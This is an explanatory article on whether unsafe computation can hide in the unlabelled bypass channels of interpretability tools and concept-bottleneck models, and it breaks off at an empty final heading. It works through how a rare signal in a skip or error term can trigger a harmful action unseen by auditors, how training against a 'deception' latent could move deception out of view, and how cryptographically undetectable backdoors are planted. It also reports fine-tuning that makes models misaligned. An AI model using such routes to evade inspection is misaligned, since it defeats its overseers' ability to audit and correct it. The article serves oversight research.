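# Can unsafe computation hide in the dense bypass of an interpretable-by-design model?

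## What the dense bypass is and why designers keep it

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes in terms that people can check. One approach routes most of the network's computation through sparse components. Only a few of these are active on any one input, and each ideally stands for a single concept. Some developers train a network in this form from the start, and others convert a trained network into it. Nearly all of them keep a dense bypass, which is any channel alongside the sparse components that carries unlabelled information towards the output.

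The bypass can take three forms. One is an error term, the difference between the original network's output and that of its interpretable replacement, which researchers add back so that the rewritten network behaves like the original. Another is a learned linear map that runs directly from a layer's input to its output. The third is an unlabelled side channel, a block of numbers that the model uses alongside its named concepts. An auditor who reads only the labelled parts misses what passes through the bypass, so the model may still behave unsafely when those parts look safe.

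### Activations and the residual stream

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. For a given input, the list of numbers that a layer produces is its activation, and each number in the list belongs to one artificial neuron. Language models of the transformer type cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one running vector for each token. In a simplified form of the notation that Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda use in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), every layer updates that vector in two steps:

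x_mid = x_pre + the sum of the attention heads' outputs

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on one token at a time. Both add their output to the token's vector, so at any depth the vector equals its starting value plus the outputs of every earlier attention head and MLP. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Because it is a sum, they can replace one term with a readable approximation and add back what the approximation missed as a separate term.

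Reading neurons one at a time rarely works because many are "polysemantic", meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains that a suspected cause is superposition, in which a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons and therefore spreads each concept across many neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders and the error added back

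A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its standard form, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues set out in *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), has two steps. Writing h for the activation:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder produces the sparse code z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation ĥ of the original activation. Each entry of z is a latent, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction it adds to ĥ. The code is much longer than the activation. Gemma Scope 2, an open collection of such tools for Google's Gemma 3 language models, includes dictionaries with about 16,000 to a million latents, trained with a target of 10 to 150 active at a time. The function σ sets most entries to zero. A TopK function keeps only the K largest entries, while a JumpReLU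 keeps only those above a learned threshold.

The reconstruction error is the activation minus its reconstruction, e = h − ĥ, so h = ĥ + e exactly. Researchers usually report the error's size as the variance unexplained, which is the average squared error divided by the average squared error of always guessing the mean activation. McDougall and colleagues point out that this figure measures only reconstruction, not the error's causal effect on the model's later predictions. An error can therefore be small by this measure and still have a large effect on those predictions, or the reverse.

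Circuit tracing, a method from the AI company Anthropic, depends on adding the error back. Researchers replace a language model's MLPs with sparse substitutes and draw a graph of how the active latents influence one another on a single prompt. Without the error, the resulting model is a rough copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues report that their largest version for an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts, after they had removed the easiest cases. To study a prompt, they therefore build a "local" replacement model, which restores the missing error at every layer and freezes the attention patterns, so that its outputs on that prompt match the original's exactly. *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, also distinguishes a full replacement, which runs on reconstructions alone, from a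 local one, which corrects them with the error.

The drawback of the exact match is that the resulting graphs contain error nodes that nobody can interpret. These nodes feed into latents but have no inputs of their own, so they "pop out of nowhere", as Ameisen and colleagues put it.

### Transcoders and the learned linear skip

An SAE describes an activation at one point in the network and leaves open what a layer does to its input. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder but a different target: it reads the input of an MLP and tries to reproduce the MLP's output. Dunefsky and colleagues train it by minimising

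‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output, the left-hand term rewards fidelity and the right-hand term penalises the total activity of the latents. Their reason for preferring it concerns generality. With SAEs, a researcher can establish that a latent for Polish surnames switched on some later latent in one particular text, but the neurons in between may react differently in the next text. With transcoders, the direct influence of one latent on a later one at the same token is the earlier latent's activation multiplied by a fixed number, which depends on the weights alone and holds for every input.

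The skip transcoder adds a bypass to this design. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose proposed it in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), with the following equation:

f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

Its terms work as follows:

- W₁x + b₁ gives every latent a score for the current input.
- TopK keeps the K highest scores (32, 64 or 128 in the experiments) and sets the others to zero.
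- W₂ turns the surviving scores into a sum of K output directions, which researchers can try to label.
- W_skip x passes the entire input through one learned matrix. It is active on every token and has no labels.
- b₂ is a constant vector, the same for all inputs.

At the start of training, W₂ and W_skip are zero and b₂ is the MLP's average output, so the transcoder begins as a constant function. The sparse part and the skip are then trained together to minimise the mean squared error. Apart from the cap of K active latents, nothing in the objective favours the readable sparse part or limits how much of the output the skip computes.

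The argument for the skip is about rank, the number of independent directions a linear map can act on. An MLP behaves like a different linear map in each region of its input space, and these maps tend to have high rank. A transcoder with 32 active latents can only apply a map of rank 32 or less, on activations that are often thousands of numbers long. W_skip doesn't have this limit. McDougall and colleagues add that part of what an MLP does appears to be linear, such as rotating a feature that is already present, and that a transcoder without a skip would have to use latents for it.

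Paulo and colleagues measured the gain by replacing a model's MLP output with each tool's output. In Pythia 160M with 32 active latents, a plain transcoder raised the model's prediction loss by 1.23% and a skip transcoder by 0.73%. With 64 active latents, the increases were 1.46% and 0.59%. In the larger Gemma 2 2B, an SAE raised the loss by 1.60% and a skip transcoder by 0.53%. The latents were also slightly easier to explain with the skip. In Pythia 160M with 32 active latents, a language model given a written description of a latent could tell texts that activate it from texts that don't with 80.9% accuracy, against 78.7% without the skip.

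These interpretability scores measure only the latents, so the finding that the skip does not reduce interpretability applies only to the part of the tool that was already readable. Nobody scored W_skip. Paulo and colleagues left its analysis to future work and suggested starting by breaking the matrix down into its main directions. Later projects have still adopted the design. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) concentrates on skip transcoders because of these results, and the Gemma Scope 2 suite, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced on 19 December 2025, includes them for every layer of the Gemma 3 models.

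A skip transcoder still reproduces the MLP's output imperfectly. In circuit tracing, researchers add the difference back as an error term, so a single layer can have both a linear skip and an error term alongside its latents.

### Concept bottlenecks and the side channel

SAEs and transcoders find their latents without supervision and people label them afterwards, whereas a concept bottleneck model starts with concepts that people have specified. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes a network that first predicts these concepts and then uses only those predictions to reach its answer. The original tests were grading osteoarthritis and identifying bird species. A bird classifier might predict "black wings" and "medium-sized" and derive the species from such attributes. A user who notices a wrongly predicted concept can correct it and see how the answer changes.

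A side channel lets the predictor use information other than the concepts. Debot and Marra describe the general structure in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025). One function maps the input to the concepts, another maps it to a second representation, and a predictor combines the two. The second representation may be a vector of unlabelled numbers or something more constrained, such as a choice among learned rules. Papers in this field also call the side channel a "residual" or a "sidepath".

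Debot and Marra give an example of a readable predictor that explains little about the model's answer. Suppose the final step is a linear layer, whose weights anyone can inspect, and the side channel is a single neuron that already encodes the answer. The weights would reveal that the model copied the neuron and didn't use the concepts, but the reason for the answer would lie in the unlabelled network that computed the neuron.

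A concept's representation can also hold information that its label doesn't describe, even without a separate channel. Leakage is information in a concept's representation, or in a side channel, beyond what the named concepts mean. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) gives the example of a variable labeled "sports" that also encodes gender. An auditor who changes the variable will correctly predict the effect on the output but misdescribe what the variable contains. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines one form of leakage using mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Under this definition, a concept's representation leaks when it reveals more about the answer than the true concept label does. The paper also treats side channels as a direct route for leakage.

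### Fitted afterwards or trained in

Researchers fit SAEs and transcoders to a model whose weights no longer change, and the model's own forward pass (the computation from input to output) contains no bypass of this sort. The reconstruction error is real activity in that model that a particular dictionary fails to express. McDougall and colleagues note that SAEs completely miss some features that wider SAEs capture, so the same computation can sit in the error of one SAE and among the latents of another. By contrast, researchers fit the linear skip, W_skip, to approximate the MLP's behaviour, and the original model need not contain any matrix like it.

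Other models have the sparse part in their own forward pass. Concept bottleneck models are one example. Codebooks are another kind of sparse layer, which researchers insert into a network and fine-tune until it is a working component. Steerling-8B, the language model of Madsen and colleagues, also has its sparse part in the forward pass, although it computes an error term by subtraction, much as an SAE user would. In such models, training shapes the readable part and the bypass at the same time, and there is no earlier model to use in checking how computation is divided between them.

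*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice et al., 2026) describes what can go wrong when a model's output is the sum of a concept-based prediction and an unlabelled term from a side channel. For example, a model might be meant to recognise apples from their roundness and size, but have a side channel that can also pick up texture. If texture is the easier cue, the side channel quickly fits the target, which leaves little error to correct, and the concept part stops learning. The model then has a readable component that contributes little to its output, even if nobody intended this.

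### Why designers keep the bypass

The main reason is that the readable parts are incomplete, and accuracy falls without something to make up the difference. Barbiero and colleagues put the argument in terms of information. A model computes its concepts C from its input X, so the concepts cannot hold more information about the correct answer Y than the input does. A prediction Ŷ that depends on the concepts alone cannot hold more than the concepts do:

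I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; C) ≤ I(Y; X)

When the concept list omits something useful, the right-hand inequality is strict and some accuracy is unattainable. Espinosa Zarlenga gives the example of an animal classifier without the concept "scales", which will struggle with reptiles no matter how well it is trained. Complete lists are rare because annotation is expensive and few people can say in advance which concepts a future task will need. According to Debot and Marra, models with a side channel often match the accuracy of opaque networks regardless of the concept list. Recent designs therefore keep the side channel and refine it. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), for instance, describes a side channel that updates when a user corrects a concept statistically related to it.

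A side channel can also make up for a predictor that is too simple. Debot and Marra consider a task whose answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts, A and B, is present. The two concepts fully determine the answer, but no linear layer can compute it from them. If the side channel supplies the combinations "A without B" and "B without A", the linear layer only has to add them. Requiring an interpretable predictor may therefore increase the amount of information that passes through the uninterpretable side channel.

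For language models, Ameisen and colleagues attribute part of their error to dictionaries that are too small to hold a latent for every concept the model may know. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits SAE error into a part that can be linearly predicted from the activation and a part that can't, and finds that both hurt performance by adding to the model's loss.

However, models may also rely on the bypass when they don't need it. Debot and Marra trained several models to add two handwritten digits shown in pictures. The concepts were the digits themselves, which are enough to determine the sum, and some of the models had predictors flexible enough to do the addition. Even these models relied heavily on the bypass when trained for accuracy alone. Use of a bypass is therefore weak evidence that the concept list was too short, and no evidence that anyone meant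 to hide something.

Espinosa Zarlenga defends the practice, arguing that when concepts are incomplete, a model needs some leakage to be both accurate and open to correction, and that even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. The argument is persuasive about usefulness, but the difference still matters to an auditor. A strict bottleneck with a missing concept makes mistakes, but its predictions depend only on its concepts, whereas a model with a bypass may be right or wrong for reasons its concepts do not show. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges the worry that leakage lets models exploit misleading shortcuts, but sets it aside as a general problem of neural networks.

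### Goal-relevant computation and how it could get there

The safety concern with a large bypass is that it may carry goal-relevant computation, meaning computation whose removal or change would alter which outcomes the model's behaviour favours. Much of what passes through the bypass may only concern spelling, formatting or word frequency, so its size alone is not a safety problem. In a coding assistant, for example, part of the bypass is goal-relevant if deleting it stops the assistant from inserting security vulnerabilities into its code, but not if deleting it only makes the assistant's comments clumsier. Testing for this requires ablation, which means removing or replacing a component's value to see what changes downstream.

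One example from Ameisen and colleagues comes close to the concern. They used scrambled spelling to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, for malware, and it refused. When they traced the refusal, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not recover the refusal's origin. A poor fit was to be expected because the prompt was unlike ordinary text, and refusing was desirable behaviour. But whether to help with malware is a goal-relevant decision, and on this prompt the readable parts did not explain how the model made it.

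Goal-relevant computation could come to sit in a bypass in three different ways, and each calls for its own evidence.

Ordinary training may leave unsafe computation in the bypass because a dictionary lacks the right latent, or because a side channel happens to learn faster than the concepts. Nobody is deliberately hiding the computation in these cases, so researchers can study trained models directly by measuring what the bypass contains, ablating it on a broad range of inputs, and seeing which behaviours change.

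Training pressure on the readable part of a model may push unsafe computation into the dense bypass. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever a latent labelled "deception" is active. Training can lower the penalty by removing the deceptive computation or by moving it into a channel the penalty does not cover. Measurements on models trained without such a penalty cannot show which happens. Researchers would need to train one model with the penalty and a comparison model without it, then check whether the penalty removes the deceptive behaviour or only stops the labelled latent from activating.

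An adversary may also plant unsafe computation in the bypass as a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a particular input feature, the trigger, appears. Someone who controls the training data or the weights could try this because auditors look elsewhere, and could choose a trigger that no test set contains. Averages over ordinary inputs are of little use for detecting a backdoor, because it does nothing on those inputs. The relevant evidence is proofs about what inspection can and cannot find, and trials in which one team plants a backdoor and another searches for it. The correct answer is known in these trials, but a successful search shows only that the method can find backdoors about as well hidden as the one planted.

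## What a linear or dense channel is able to compute

A linear map can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, so it cannot apply a threshold or treat one case differently from another. A linear skip may therefore look too simple to matter for safety, because anything like a decision would have to happen in the sparse part, where people can read it. Paulo and colleagues found that the skip didn't lower the latents' interpretability scores, and they believe it frees the latents to represent the layer's important features.

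This reassurance applies only to what the channel computes by itself. A later layer can apply a threshold to the channel's output, and an error term or side channel may be nonlinear.

### Adding the error back restores the whole vector

When researchers insert an SAE into a model and add its reconstruction error e back to its reconstruction ĥ, the next layer receives the original activation, h = ĥ + e. The model therefore behaves exactly as before, however good or bad the dictionary is. Even if every latent is off and the reconstruction is zero, the error equals the entire activation and the model's outputs stay the same. An exact match with the original model is thus no evidence that the latents capture what matters.

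The sparse part in this arrangement describes the computation without restricting it, so the rest of the computation doesn't have to pass through the latents. A researcher can still test a latent by changing it, because the change reaches the next layer. If the output changes as a result, the latent's direction has a causal role.

A strict concept bottleneck does impose a restriction, because its prediction Ŷ can hold no more information about the answer Y than the concepts C do. With a side channel Z, the limit becomes

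I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; C, Z)

If Z contains a full copy of the input X, the right-hand side equals I(Y; X), the same limit that applies to an opaque network.

A linear skip can also pass on everything. Paulo and colleagues point out that researchers can turn a skip transcoder for an MLP into one for the residual stream by adding the identity matrix I to its skip. The next state of the residual stream is x + MLP(x), so the converted tool approximates it as

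W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + (W_skip + I)x + b₂

The algebra is correct and the conversion is convenient, but the enlarged skip now carries the running total of all the earlier layers. Although the identity matrix is about as simple as a linear map can be, it transmits the result of any computation those layers have performed, however complicated. A transformer has this path even without a transcoder, because the residual stream runs past every MLP.

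### How a linear map can feed a conditional decision

In a linear map with inputs b and t, raising b by one changes the output by the same amount whether t is 0 or 1. A conditional decision requires the effect of b to depend on t, so a linear map alone cannot compute one.

Now suppose that a layer passes on three numbers, a, b and t. The latents cover only a and b, and the linear skip copies t. A unit in a later layer computes

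ReLU(8t − 6)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. At t = 0 the unit's value is 0, and at t = 1 it is 2. If the model takes a harmful action whenever this value exceeds 1, then t decides the action. For any given a and b, the latents are identical in the two cases, so an auditor who reads them sees no difference between the safe case and the harmful one.

The threshold also makes the unit ignore weak signals. At t = 0.5 its value is still 0, whereas a linear unit that reached 2 at t = 1 would already be at 1. A small change to the later unit makes the decision depend on a labelled input as well. Let b be either −1 or 1, and let the unit compute

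g = ReLU(b + 8t − 8)

When t = 0, g is 0 for both values of b. When t = 1, g is 0 if b = −1 and 1 if b = 1. The skip only copies t, but t determines whether the labelled input b affects g.

Auditors can follow the skip because its matrix is fixed. Someone who has found the later unit can multiply the unit's input weights by W_skip to see which input directions feed it. Paulo and colleagues did not run circuit experiments, but they think the skip is unlikely to obstruct gradient-based circuit tracing, since researchers already know how to include linear skips in it. A sparse tool fitted to the later layer might even have a latent for the unit. But it is hard for an auditor to know where to start, because W_skip is active on every token and, in this example, nothing in the first layer's latents would lead them to look for t.

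### Why a small share of the variance can decide the output

Researchers often judge a dictionary by its variance unexplained, and the same example shows how little this can reveal about effects. Suppose a and b each have variance 1, and t equals 1 on one token in 10,000 and 0 on the rest. The variance of t is then

0.0001 × 0.9999 ≈ 0.0001

The three variances add up to about 2.0001, and t accounts for about 0.005% of that. A reconstruction that is perfect except for t would explain 99.995% of the variance but miss the only number that determines the output.

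The gap arises because a signal's variance depends on how often and how strongly it varies, while its effect also depends on the weights that later layers apply to it. Here the later unit multiplies t by 8. Training a dictionary to minimise squared error does little to make it learn t, because omitting t adds about 0.0001 to the error per token on average, compared with 1 for omitting a. If a linear skip already copies t, omitting it from the latents adds no error.

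Testing the effect directly helps only if the test includes the rare case where t = 1. If an auditor sets t to zero on 1,000 randomly chosen tokens, there is about a 90% chance that t was already zero on all of them and the test changes nothing.

Trained networks also show a gap between variance and effect, even without rare inputs. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two independent features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard feature was whether the number of 1s among four other entries was odd. The networks reported both perfectly on new inputs, and computed both answers linearly from the last hidden layer.

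The easy feature nevertheless explained over 50% of the variance in that layer, and the hard one only about 5% (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *Representation biases*). A plot of the two directions with the most variance showed clusters for the easy feature and almost no trace of the hard one. A dictionary that reproduced everything in this layer except the hard feature's share would leave about 5% of the variance unexplained, but the network would probably have to guess one of its two answers.

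Part of the imbalance comes from the order of learning. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still accounted for more variance. The rest arises because a hard feature can be computed in many ways, which can spread its variance over several intermediate patterns. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance due to every pattern of its four inputs.

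These results don't mean that directions with little variance are usually important. In the same small network, all but two dimensions of the last hidden layer must be irrelevant to the answers, because the network has only two outputs. An auditor who gave every direction equal weight would spend most of their time on irrelevant ones.

Causal tests can separate the two, but Lampinen and colleagues describe limits on these tests as well. Researchers usually intervene on features they have already found with another tool, so any bias in that tool carries over to the tests. A strong intervention on one feature can also overwhelm the contributions of others and make that feature look like the only cause. For example, an auditor might amplify a latent labelled "deception", see the model deceive, and wrongly conclude that deception always depends on that latent.

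### Decisions inside the error and the side channel

The reconstruction error is a nonlinear function of the activation, even for a tool that has a linear skip. For an SAE,

e = h − W_dec σ(W_enc h + b_enc) − b_dec

and σ, which switches latents on and off, is nonlinear. Take a dictionary with two latents, one for each coordinate of h, and a rule that keeps only the larger. For h = (3, 2), the reconstruction is (3, 0) and the error is (0, 2). For h = (3, 4), the reconstruction is (0, 4) and the error is (3, 0). The first coordinate of the error has jumped from 0 to 3 although the first coordinate of the activation never changed.

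This jump disappears when the two parts are added together, so it comes from the dictionary and not from the original model. Because of the jump, though, no fixed matrix describes the error, and an auditor cannot inspect the error's weights as they could inspect W_skip.

A transcoder's error can contain the model's own decisions. It is the MLP's output minus everything that the transcoder reproduces:

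e = MLP(x) − W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) − W_skip x − b₂

Suppose the MLP computes g from the example above, with b equally likely to be −1 or 1 and independent of t, and no latent represents g. The linear skip that minimises squared error gives about 0.5 whenever t = 1, because its response to t cannot depend on b. The error term makes up the difference between the skip's output and g.

| t | b | MLP output g | Linear skip | Error term |
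|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | about 0.5 | about −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

The skip shows that t matters, but the choice between 0 and 1 is in the error. An auditor who fully understood W_skip would still not know what the MLP does when t = 1.

A side channel can also hold decisions, because an ordinary neural network usually computes it. The example from Debot and Marra, in which the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present, shows why a model might need this even when its concepts are sufficient. Let A and B be 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. A linear predictor calculates a score w₁A + w₂B + c and answers "yes" when the score is positive. The task, known as XOR, then requires:

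- c < 0, because the answer is "no" when neither concept is present.
- w₁ + c > 0 and w₂ + c > 0, because either concept alone means "yes".
- w₁ + w₂ + c < 0, because both together mean "no".

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0. Since c is negative, w₁ + w₂ + c is also positive, which contradicts the last condition. No choice of weights works, so the side channel has to supply the missing combinations of concepts.

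The final step in this model is fully readable, and every fact it needs is a named concept, but the reasoning happens in the side channel. Debot and Marra saw the same pattern in their digit-addition experiment. Models that could only combine the concepts linearly were accurate when they depended on the side channel and inaccurate when they didn't. One design could select among learned logic rules, which should have avoided the problem, but it didn't use this ability until the researchers changed how it learned the rules.

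An auditor who compares a side channel with one concept at a time can also miss that the channel carries the XOR of A and B. If A and B are independent and each is present half the time, their XOR has no correlation with either concept alone, although the two together determine it completely.

### Small linear changes with broad effects

The weights in the gating example are invented. Evidence that small linear additions can redirect a real language model comes mostly from fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data. A common method, LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small adapter beside them. In a rank-one adapter, a weight matrix W that used to produce Wx produces

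Wx + s(v · x)u

where v and u are learned vectors and s is a fixed scale. The adapter reads a single number, v · x, from its input and adds that multiple of the direction u to the output. A skip matrix can do this for thousands of directions at once.

Rank-one adapters can cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo et al., 2025) gives a minimal demonstration using a rank-one adapter and datasets of harmful advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes, and even with a single rank-one adapter, but notes that researchers still disagree about why narrow data has such broad effects.

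Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment with a single rank-one adapter on the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They trained the adapter on risky financial advice and then asked the model eight ordinary questions, 50 times each. A second language model scored the answers from 0 to 100, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The rate of misaligned answers rose sharply after the training.

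In the same experiments, the result depended heavily on the data. About 40 examples of good advice seemed to remove the misalignment, and further risky training didn't bring it back, but the good answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. They also didn't find the sharp internal transition that Turner and colleagues had reported. The broad effect of a rank-one change therefore has independent support, but its strength and permanence are less certain.

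In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 pieces of code with security flaws, then asked it eight questions unrelated to code. The share of all responses that were coherent and misaligned fell as the adapter's rank rose, from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. It was close to zero when they retrained all the weights. They suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little room to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, and instead strengthens a general tendency to misbehave that the model already has.

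Their evidence for this pattern is limited because it comes from one training run per rank, and the higher-rank adapters also fitted the training data better, so rank was not the only difference. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. The choice of data may explain why Rao and colleagues saw a strong effect at 14 billion parameters, since Drake and Eberstadt found openly harmful medical advice far more potent than insecure code.

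Other experiments add or remove a direction while the model runs, without training an adapter. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) extracted a direction from a model misaligned by a rank-one adapter. They added it to the original model and removed it from the misaligned model and two others fine-tuned from the same original. Drake and Eberstadt added such a direction to models that shared only their initial training with the source model. These models gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same size. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own direction cut the rate from about 21% to 10%, while removing a random direction left it near 22%.

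Half of the misalignment survived the removal of the direction, so a single direction can matter a great deal without being the only route to the behaviour. Adding the same direction to the ordinary instruction-tuned model produced no misaligned responses out of 800, although a direction built by a different method raised that model's rate to 11.5%.

Research on refusal had already developed in a similar way. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) found a single refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models. Removing it largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026) compared 11 sets of requests, including unsafe, incomplete and impossible ones, and found clearly different directions for different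 kinds of refusal. Adding any of these directions still made the model refuse more often, by similar amounts. But removing the safety direction left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for requests that a model should decline for other reasons.

Joad and colleagues also found SAE latents that were active during refusals, some across many kinds of refusal and others in only a few. A direction that strongly affects behaviour can therefore be visible in the sparse part. The experiments on refusal and misalignment show how much one direction can change behaviour, but they do not show that such directions tend to end up in a bypass.

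Even a constant can switch on a conditional response. Consider a unit that computes ReLU(8t − 9), which is 0 at both t = 0 and t = 1. Adding 3 inside the brackets gives ReLU(8t − 6), the unit from the earlier example, which is 0 at t = 0 and 2 at t = 1. The added 3 has no variance and holds no information about the input. The bias b₂ in a skip transcoder is a constant of this kind.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025, *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*) observed something similar in Gemma 3 12B. They trained one fixed vector to make the model choose risky options when a trigger was present and safe options otherwise. Although they added the vector at the same position on every prompt, the model followed the rule almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. Later attention heads seem to have made the behaviour depend on the trigger, because it failed when the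 researchers restored those heads' original queries, the vectors that determine which earlier tokens a head attends to.

Small additions can also bring out useful abilities. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained rank-one adapters on the attention and MLP matrices of every layer of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The adapters had less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model, and they recovered between 73% and 90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning on three reasoning tests. All 448 adapters together produced this effect, and attempts to steer the model with individual directions were inconclusive. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that trained constant vectors came close to full fine-tuning on mathematics for nearly all the model and dataset combinations tested.

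That paper's explanation is that a constant vector can only amplify features the network already has. On this view, a small linear change has broad effects because it selects among abilities that the rest of the network supplies. This weakens the argument that a linear bypass is too simple to be dangerous, since the bypass would only need to carry the selecting signal. It also suggests that such a signal cannot create an ability that the later layers lack.

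A low-rank channel is also easier to inspect than a full skip matrix. Each of the 448 adapters produces one number per token, so Ward and colleagues could check which texts made that number large. They found these numbers about as interpretable as ordinary MLP neurons, and an SAE trained on all 448 gave clearer features. Density alone therefore doesn't make a channel unreadable, although a skip that uses thousands of directions would take much more work to inspect.

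### Capacity and actual use

The worked examples show that a bypass can carry a signal that decides an output while the latents reveal nothing, but they assume that the model has learned to use t and that the dictionary has no latent for it. The fine-tuning experiments don't test this combination, because the researchers chose training data to change the models' behaviour and did not require the change to stay out of a sparse dictionary's latents.

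Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, so no one without the key can read any intermediate result. Lampinen and colleagues use it as an extreme example to show that a system can compute reliably without holding any of its information in an easily readable form. They add that the method is too slow for many practical uses, and that similar practical limits may push trained networks towards simpler representations. To find out how often ordinary training leaves goal-relevant computation in a bypass, researchers need to measure the error in trained models and test what it does.

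## What proofs say about backdoors that inspection cannot find

An adversary who trains a model can plant a backdoor in it, and cryptographers have proved that some such backdoors would be undetectable by any practical method of inspection. Their theorems concern classifiers in general, and none deals with a model with a readable part and a dense bypass. Whether a theorem applies to such a model depends on the kind of network the proof requires and on how much of the training the adversary controls.

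### Black-box and white-box undetectability

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can measure the classifier's accuracy on its own records. But a dishonest company could keep a secret key to the classifier and sell customers small changes to their applications that guarantee approval, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount.

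The formal definition compares an honest training algorithm with a dishonest one. The dishonest algorithm returns a classifier together with a key, and anyone who holds the key can turn an input into a similar one that receives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test A satisfies

|Pr[A flags a backdoored model] − Pr[A flags an honest model]| ≤ negl(n)

Here n is a security parameter, comparable to the length of a cryptographic key. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The term negl(n) stands for a quantity that eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and every other inverse power of n.

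A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from a clean one. Black-box tests can only submit inputs and read outputs, while white-box tests also receive the architecture and every weight. Interpretability tools are white-box tests. Fitting a sparse dictionary to a model's activations and reading the dictionary's latents is efficient, so a white-box undetectable backdoor would defeat this method and every other efficient tool.

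### What holds for any model and what holds only for some

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that an attacker can plant a black-box undetectable backdoor whatever the training procedure. They assume that secure digital signatures exist, which is true if one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

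The attacker adds such a check beside the original network. If part of the input is a valid signature on the rest, the check overrides the network's answer, and otherwise the network behaves as before. Testers who cannot forge a signature never see the override. Even having a collection of triggered inputs doesn't help them construct new ones, a property the paper calls non-replicability.

This attacker must be able to edit the finished network. The check is not hidden, so an auditor who reads the weights might discover it. But even with the weights, no efficient procedure can find an input that triggers it. Further training may not remove it, because an attacker can rewrite any network as three copies that take a majority vote. Changing any single weight then has no effect on the output, so gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves the network unchanged.

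The white-box theorems cover only particular training methods. The main one is random Fourier features, in which the trainer draws the weights of a single hidden layer at random, applies a cosine to its outputs, and trains only the final linear layer. The proof assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard. The task is to tell purely random data from data with a faint periodic pattern along a secret direction. This problem is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids called lattices, on which much quantum-resistant cryptography relies.

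For random Fourier features, the attacker only needs to control the random numbers. The training code and data can be what the client specified, so a certificate of correct training does not protect the client unless it also covers where the random numbers came from. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues give a similar construction for a random network with one hidden ReLU layer. It relies on the hardness of sparse PCA, which here is the problem of detecting that random data vary slightly more along a secret direction with few non-zero entries.

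Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, point out that these white-box results apply only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. That distribution defines what counts as an honest model, and deep trained networks have no such reference. White-box undetectability is still a conjecture for ordinary deep networks, as Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, acknowledge about their own attack on image classifiers.

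### How the 2026 results change the picture

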